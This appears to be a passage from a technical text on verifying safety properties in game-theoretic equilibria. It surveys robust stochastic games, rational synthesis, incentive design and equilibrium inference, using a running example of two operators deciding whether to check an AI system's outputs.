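*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which the probabilities of moving between states are known only within intervals. It defines a robust Nash equilibrium as a strategy profile that remains an equilibrium for every set of probabilities within those intervals. In the approximate version, ε is a payoff tolerance, so no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, under any of the allowed probabilities. The paper uses this version for games without a time limit, where exact equilibria may not exist.

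In their experiments, they took existing models and let every transition probability other than 0 and 1 vary up or down by a separate epsilon, usually 0.01. This epsilon measures uncertainty about the environment and is unrelated to how much payoff a player would give up. In a model of two robots on a grid, the computed total for both robots fell from 1.55 to 1.50 in the smallest version. In a larger version with 20,450 states, it fell from 0.49 to 0.40, and the running time rose from about 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

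He and Parker look for robust equilibria, which are profiles that are equilibria whatever the true probabilities are, and select one with the highest total payoff under the worst probabilities. This is useful for recommending a plan, but a verifier using the universal check wants to cover everything people might do, and so needs the profiles that are equilibria for at least one allowed set of probabilities. More uncertainty makes the first group of profiles smaller and the second larger.

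The same distinction applies to uncertain payoffs, since a profile may be an equilibrium for all possible payoffs or only for some. In the game where checking pays 1.000 and relying pays 0.999, an error of up to $\delta = 0.002$ leaves open which choice is better, so no profile is an equilibrium for all possible payoffs. A universal check restricted to profiles that are would pass for any property, because there are no such profiles. The check at tolerance $2\delta$ includes every profile that is an equilibrium for some possible payoffs, and it correctly fails.

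A payoff tolerance can't replace probability intervals. If the model underestimates how often a harmful output gets past a check, its calculated probability of harm is wrong even when people play exactly as predicted. The verifier then has to evaluate the property under the worst probabilities the intervals allow, as well as choose a payoff tolerance.

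## What to do when the property holds in some equilibria but not in all

If a property passes the existential check and fails the universal one, safe behaviour is stable but not assured. Before choosing a remedy, the verifier should examine the unsafe equilibrium that the failed check found. If a player in it is indifferent between a safe and an unsafe action, a small change in payoffs may be enough. If players behave unsafely because they expect the others to, as in "neither checks" in OPERATORS, the remedy has to change those expectations or make safe behaviour worthwhile regardless of them.

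A new AI policy or new incentives give the most assurance, because they can make every equilibrium safe. The other remedies leave the unsafe equilibrium in place and need evidence about how people actually behave.

### Changing the AI system's policy

Suppose the AI system in OPERATORS shows each output to operator 1 first. Operator 2 then sees the output and whether operator 1 checked it. The payoffs stay the same. If operator 1 has checked, operator 2 gets 4 by checking and 3 by skipping, so operator 2 checks. Operator 1 can foresee this and checks too. "Both check" is now the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

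"Neither checks" is still a Nash equilibrium, because operator 2 might plan never to check, and operator 1 would then get 0 by checking. The new policy therefore works only if operator 1 is more than 75% sure that operator 2 will respond to a check by checking. That is easier to believe when operator 2 can see the check. If the operators play forever and care about long-run averages, never checking is subgame-perfect again, because operator 2's gain of 1 from responding to a single check doesn't change its average.

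Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi introduced non-cooperative rational synthesis, which automates the search for a policy that makes every equilibrium among the people satisfy the property. Verification searches for one bad equilibrium under a given policy. Synthesis is harder because it must also search over policies, and each policy changes which profiles are equilibria. A policy can prevent a bad run from being an equilibrium outcome either by making the run impossible or by ensuring that somebody in it would gain by deviating.

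Condurache and colleagues turn this into a game between two imaginary players, Constructor and Spoiler. Constructor chooses the system's actions, while Spoiler chooses everyone else's and tries to produce a run that violates the specification. Constructor can respond by naming an agent that misses its goal in that run and showing how it could have reached it. In their example, the system's strategy leads to violations only when agent 1 plays $b$. Agent 1 could have reached its goal by playing $a$, so none of the violating runs is an equilibrium run and the strategy is a solution.

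Bruyère and Raskin compare the difficulty of verification and synthesis when each person wants to reach a target. Verifying a policy is coNP-complete, and synthesis, which here means deciding whether a suitable policy exists, is PSPACE-complete. If people also want to reach their targets at the lowest cost, verification remains coNP-complete, but synthesis is EXPTIME-hard with two or more people and may be undecidable. With one person, synthesis can be solved in exponential time.

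The number of people greatly affects how much computation synthesis takes. Condurache and colleagues show that when players move simultaneously, synthesis is in PSPACE for several simple kinds of goal, including reaching a set of states and staying within one. For any fixed number of players, it takes only polynomial time. Synthesis is therefore much more realistic for a team of two or three operators than for an open platform with thousands of users.

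*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where people make no empty threats. Its algorithm uses two provers and a challenger. The first prover chooses the system's policy, the challenger answers with a response that leads to a bad run, and the second prover tries to show that this response is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The first prover can't see the argument between the other two, because a real system has to commit to one policy in advance and can't change it to suit each argument. For parity goals, the problem is in 2EXPTIME, or EXPTIME if the number of people is fixed.

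Chance makes synthesis even harder. Koide and colleagues give a triple-exponential algorithm for players who may randomise but base their choices only on the current state. If each strategy can depend only on a limited number of recently visited states, the problem is in EXPTIME. A close variant is undecidable even when the players don't randomise and have finite memory.

All of these results assume that everybody sees everything. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, prove that synthesis with deterministic strategies remains decidable when the players can be ranked by how much they observe and the people observe at least as much as the system. They suggest assuming that people see everything, so that the resulting system is robust whatever people actually see. This assumption is cautious for Nash equilibria in deterministic strategies. A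 person who faces fixed strategies can plan any deviation in advance without observing anything, so extra information removes no equilibria and may add some. With mixed strategies, a check that makes this assumption can miss failures. In DRIVERS, for example, letting driver 2 see driver 1's choice removes the mixed equilibrium in which they crash half the time.

A developer should also examine how a synthesised policy passes the check. It may pass because it leaves people with no equilibrium response at all, or because it punishes any departure from an arbitrary sequence of actions, as the task scheduler of Brenguier and colleagues does. If the deployed system is a neural network trained to imitate the synthesised policy, the verifier has to check the network's behaviour too, because the guarantee covers only the original policy.

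### Changing the incentives

If the developer can't find a suitable policy, an employer may be able to change what people gain from their choices. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2021) consider a principal with a budget $\beta$ who offers player $i$ an extra reward $\kappa_i(s)$, a whole number, each time the game visits state $s$. The scheme has to satisfy

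$$\mathrm{cost}(\kappa) = \sum_i \sum_s \kappa_i(s) \le \beta.$$

Weak implementation requires the property to hold in at least one equilibrium of the modified game. Strong implementation requires it to hold in every equilibrium, and requires at least one equilibrium to exist so that a scheme can't succeed by eliminating them all. If the property already holds in some equilibrium of the original game, weak implementation is possible with a budget of zero, so the employer needs strong implementation.

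Mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules for self-interested people, similarly distinguishes partial implementation, where some equilibrium produces the desired outcome, from full implementation, where every equilibrium does. Eric Maskin showed in 1977 that full implementation in Nash equilibrium is possible only for monotonic rules. A rule is monotonic if an outcome it selects stays selected whenever people's preferences change without that outcome falling below any alternative in anyone's ranking. This condition matters because Maskin's designer doesn't know people's preferences and needs one mechanism that works whatever they are. Gutierrez and colleagues have an easier task because they assume that the principal knows every payoff, which few employers do.

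The algorithm guesses a reward scheme and then searches the equilibrium runs of the modified game. The number of possible schemes grows quickly. In the repeated version of OPERATORS, with two players and five states, a budget of 8 allows 43,758 schemes. For LTL properties, weak and strong implementation are nonetheless both PSPACE-complete, so designing the rewards is in the same complexity class as checking a game with fixed rewards. For GR(1) properties, weak implementation is NP-complete. Strong implementation is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because the algorithm has to find a scheme and then rule out every bad equilibrium. The principal can find the smallest sufficient budget by binary search.

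A later version, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023), adds an example with two robots on a three-by-two grid. Each robot travels back and forth between two opposite corners and can pass through either of two middle squares. It loses 1 for each move and gains 3 for each arrival, so it averages 1/2 per move on either route. As a result, in some equilibria the robots repeatedly meet in the same middle square. Giving the first robot an extra 1 for each arrival by one route raises its average on that route to 1, and a similar reward steers the second robot to the other route. With these rewards, the robots stay apart from some point on in every equilibrium.

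This removes only collisions that recur forever, so the robots can still meet any finite number of times. The result also relies on strategies having finite memory. With unlimited memory, a robot could take the wrong route on its 10th trip, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on, and still average 1. The two robots could then keep meeting forever, though less and less often.

The cost formula counts the rewards on offer, which can differ greatly from what the principal pays. The first robot's reward counts as 2, one for each corner, but the principal pays 1 on every trip for as long as the robot runs. In OPERATORS, by contrast, the principal may never have to pay a large bonus that the formula counts.

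### Repairing OPERATORS

The unsafe equilibrium in OPERATORS exists because an operator who checks alone gets 0. Let the employer raise this payoff to $x$ and leave the others unchanged. An operator who thinks the other will check with probability $p$ now prefers to check if

$$4p + (1-p)x > 3, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{3-x}{4-x} \quad\text{for } x < 3.$$

"Both check" becomes risk-dominant when $x$ exceeds 2. When $x$ exceeds 3, "neither checks" stops being an equilibrium.

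| Payoff for checking alone | Confidence needed in the other operator | Pure equilibria | "At least one operator checks" in the universal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 75% | both check; neither checks | fails |
| 2 | above 50% | both check; neither checks | fails |
| 2.5 | above 33% | both check; neither checks | fails |
| 3 | above 0% | both check; neither checks | fails |
| 3.5 | none | both check | passes, margin 0.5 |

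A bonus of 2.5 probably makes safe behaviour much more likely, but it doesn't change the result of either check. At 3.5, the universal check passes with a margin of 0.5 in pure strategies, because when neither operator checks, each could gain 0.5 by checking. The employer never pays the bonus in equilibrium, since neither operator checks alone.

The repair also works reasonably well if people are slightly careless. Suppose each operator independently skips some checks at random, forgoing at most 0.1 per output. If both skip a share $s$ of their checks, each forgoes $s(1-s/2)$, so $s$ can be at most about 0.106. Both operators then skip the same output at most about 1.1% of the time. An employer who needs a lower rate has to raise the bonus or find more careful operators.

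The repeated game needs a larger bonus, because at $x=3.5$ operators who care about long-run averages can still leave half of all outputs unchecked. For any $x$ between 3 and 4, each operator must average at least $x$ in an equilibrium. If they skip a share $n$ of the rounds together and check together in the rest, each averages $4-n$, so $n$ can be at most $4-x$. Mixing in lone checks doesn't raise this limit, because the pair gets less from a lone check than from a joint one. At $x=4$ the long-run share of unchecked outputs is zero in every equilibrium, though individual outputs may still go unchecked.

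Too large a bonus brings the problem back. When $x$ exceeds 5, operators who take turns checking alone average more than the 4 they get by checking together, so they can skip some rounds without doing worse. At $x=7$, they can leave half of all outputs unchecked, take turns on the rest and still average 4 each. That average is enough for an equilibrium, and the employer pays a bonus in every other round. The one-round check doesn't detect this, because its margin, $x-3$, keeps growing with the bonus.

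The employer must also be able to tell whether an operator did the check or only signed for it. If operators can collect the bonus by signing without reading, the model must include that as a third action, and the verifier must rerun its checks.

### Giving people a way to coordinate

An employer who can't change the policy or the payoffs can still tell people what to do. But unless a rule makes unsafe actions impossible, the property still fails in some equilibria, so the safety claim depends on how often people comply.

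Suppose each operator follows an instruction to check with probability $c$, independently of the other, and otherwise doesn't check. A share $(1-c)^2$ of outputs then goes unchecked, which is 4% when $c = 0.8$. Compliance also sustains itself only above the 75% threshold. Duffy and Feltovich found that subjects followed recommendations of a pure equilibrium about two thirds of the time, which would be too low here, although their subjects played a different game. A bonus that raises the lone checker's payoff to 2 lowers the threshold to 50%, so two-thirds compliance would sustain itself. A bonus too small to change the result of the universal check can therefore still make an instruction work.

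Evaluators should measure compliance in the workplace, after the novelty has worn off and operators have seen how often their colleagues comply. They should count the outputs that nobody checked, because two operators who each comply 90% of the time may skip the same outputs when they are busy. If all $n$ outputs in a sample were checked, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unchecked outputs is about $3/n$, provided that whether one output is checked doesn't depend on whether others are, and that conditions stay the same. Supporting a claim of fewer than one unchecked output in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 outputs, all of them checked.

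It is also wise to limit the damage if coordination fails. Fisman and colleagues suggest adding a second, weaker specification that the system must satisfy whatever people do. In OPERATORS, the procedure could require both operators to check, while the AI system withholds every output that neither has checked. If both operators fail to check, the result is then a delay instead of the release of a harmful output. The verifier can establish the second property by ordinary model checking, without evidence about compliance.

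### Inferring the equilibrium while the system runs

Sometimes the AI system is one of the parties that need to coordinate, such as a robot crossing a room full of people. It can then watch what the people do, infer which equilibrium they are playing and play its own part in it. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) tested this in simulation in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*. Each player heads for a goal and tries to avoid the others. With two players, the equilibria fall into two groups, depending on who goes first. With three, they fall into eight groups. In two of these, everyone circles past the others, and in the other six, the players cross one at a time in different orders.

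The robot begins with many random guesses about every player's strategy. From each guess it calculates a nearby local equilibrium, where no player gains by slightly changing strategy. Every tenth of a second, the robot compares the positions each equilibrium predicts with the positions the robot observes, and gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted well. It then follows its own strategy from the equilibrium with the greatest weight.

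In 100 simulated encounters with three players, all three had lower costs with this robot than with one that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. In a separate test, the inference also predicted the players' paths more accurately, mainly in the middle of the ten-second prediction period, when the players pass each other. But random choice is a weak baseline, because a robot that always gave way or always kept right might also have done well.

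With three players, updating one equilibrium took just under 2 milliseconds on average. The robot started with 50 equilibria, so updating them all took about a tenth of a second, which was just fast enough. With five players, it needed 150 equilibria, and a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average and 19.7 seconds when it had to update all of them. Peters and colleagues note that several processor threads could share this work.

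The method assumes the people have already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves, so it doesn't solve the problem the two operators have. It also misses any equilibrium that none of its initial guesses leads to. In the simulations, the "people" always followed an equilibrium of the same game the robot was solving, and Peters and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work.

OPERATORS shows what can go wrong when people have not agreed. Suppose the AI system initially considers "both check" and "neither checks" equally likely, and assumes that each operator departs from the equilibrium in 10% of rounds. If both operators check an output, which has probability 0.81 under the first equilibrium and 0.01 under the second, the AI system becomes about 99% confident in "both check". If only operator 1 checks, the probability is 0.09 under both, so the AI system stays at 50%. It stays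 there even after ten such rounds in a row, although they are strong evidence that the operators expect different equilibria. The designer should therefore include miscoordination as a third possibility and decide what the AI system does when miscoordination seems likely, such as withholding outputs.

The verifier can include the inference in the model as part of the AI system's fixed policy, then check again whether the property holds in every equilibrium with that policy fixed. The new check also covers people who learn to exploit the AI system's reactions, for example by skipping checks because the system takes over whenever they do.

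### Improving the outcome whichever equilibrium people play

If unsafe equilibria remain and nobody can predict which equilibrium people will play, we may still be able to show that a change makes no outcome worse. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements for this purpose. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them \$5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken. But for some pairs of games, we can show that one has a better outcome than the other without knowing how people would play either.

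Let $\Pi(G)$ be the outcome that people actually reach in game $G$. The argument uses an outcome correspondence $\Phi$, which lists, for each outcome $a$ of $G$, the outcomes that people might reach in a new game $G'$ if they would have reached $a$ in $G$, so that $\Pi(G') \in \Phi(\Pi(G))$. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every $a$, each outcome in $\Phi(a)$ is at least as good as $a$ for all players, and at least one possible outcome gets strictly better for some player.

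Such a correspondence needs an assumption about behaviour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that people play isomorphic games in corresponding ways if no action is strictly dominated. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of players and actions and in the scale of the payoffs. This assumption is much weaker than predicting an equilibrium.

A verifier can also rank outcomes by something other than the players' payoffs, such as the harm to outsiders. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* uses the term "safe improvement" for the general case. Suppose an automatic scan catches 80% of the harmful outputs that neither operator has checked, without changing the operators' payoffs. The old and new games are then isomorphic, so the operators should play them the same way. The scan prevents 80% of the harm if neither operator checks and changes nothing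 if both do.

The property "at least one operator checks" still does not hold in every equilibrium, and the remaining 20% may be too much. The conclusion also depends on the payoffs staying the same. If operators feel less responsible once they know about the scan, not checking becomes more attractive, the games are no longer isomorphic, and the scan could increase the harm.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players who act through computer programs and describes a construction called renegotiation. Each program first computes its default action. If the default actions would clash, the programs switch together to an outcome better for both players. In a version of DRIVERS with automated cars, both cars could stop whenever one was about to keep left and the other right.

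Renegotiation can backfire if it changes the defaults. In the game of Chicken that Duffy and Feltovich used, both players get nothing if both stand firm. Suppose renegotiation gives each of them 4 instead. Standing firm now gives a player 9 against an opponent who yields, compared with 7 for yielding, and 4 against an opponent who stands firm, compared with 3. Both players therefore stand firm and get 4, less than the 5.4 they would have averaged in the original game's mixed equilibrium. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original construction, players delegate to representatives who play a game with transformed payoffs, so the representatives can choose as if both standing firm still gave them nothing. This could work for AI systems whose instructions others can inspect, but a person who knows that both standing firm now gives each player 4 is unlikely to ignore it.

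### What to report

Two reports that a property "holds in equilibrium" can support very different claims, so each should specify who the players are, where their payoffs come from, which version of the AI system's policy the verifier held fixed, and which strategy profiles the check covered. Each should also confirm that an equilibrium exists and give the tolerance. If the claim depends on people playing a particular equilibrium, the report should state that assumption and give the evidence for it. The table shows an example for one round of OPERATORS, with invented figures for the evidence.

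| What to state | OPERATORS with a payoff of 3.5 for checking alone | Original OPERATORS with a written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Players and payoffs | two operators; payoffs from a trial, accurate to within 0.1 | the same, with a payoff of 0 for checking alone |
| AI system's policy | deployed version, held fixed, exact description | deployed version, held fixed, exact description |
| Property | at least one operator checks | at least one operator checks |
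| Profiles covered | all pure-strategy profiles within the tolerance | only the equilibrium in which both check |
| Does an equilibrium exist? | yes, "both check" | yes, "both check" and "neither checks" |
| Tolerance | 0.4, from 0.2 for carelessness and 0.2 for payoff errors; margin 0.5 | universal check fails at every tolerance |
| Selection assumption | none | both operators follow the procedure |
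| Evidence for it | not needed | 3,000 consecutive outputs, none unchecked |
| Result | passes the universal check | passes only the existential check; fewer than 1 output in 1,000 unchecked, at 95% confidence |

Both reports lapse when the developer retrains the AI system or the employer changes the payoffs. The second also lapses when new operators join, because its evidence describes the people who were there at the time.
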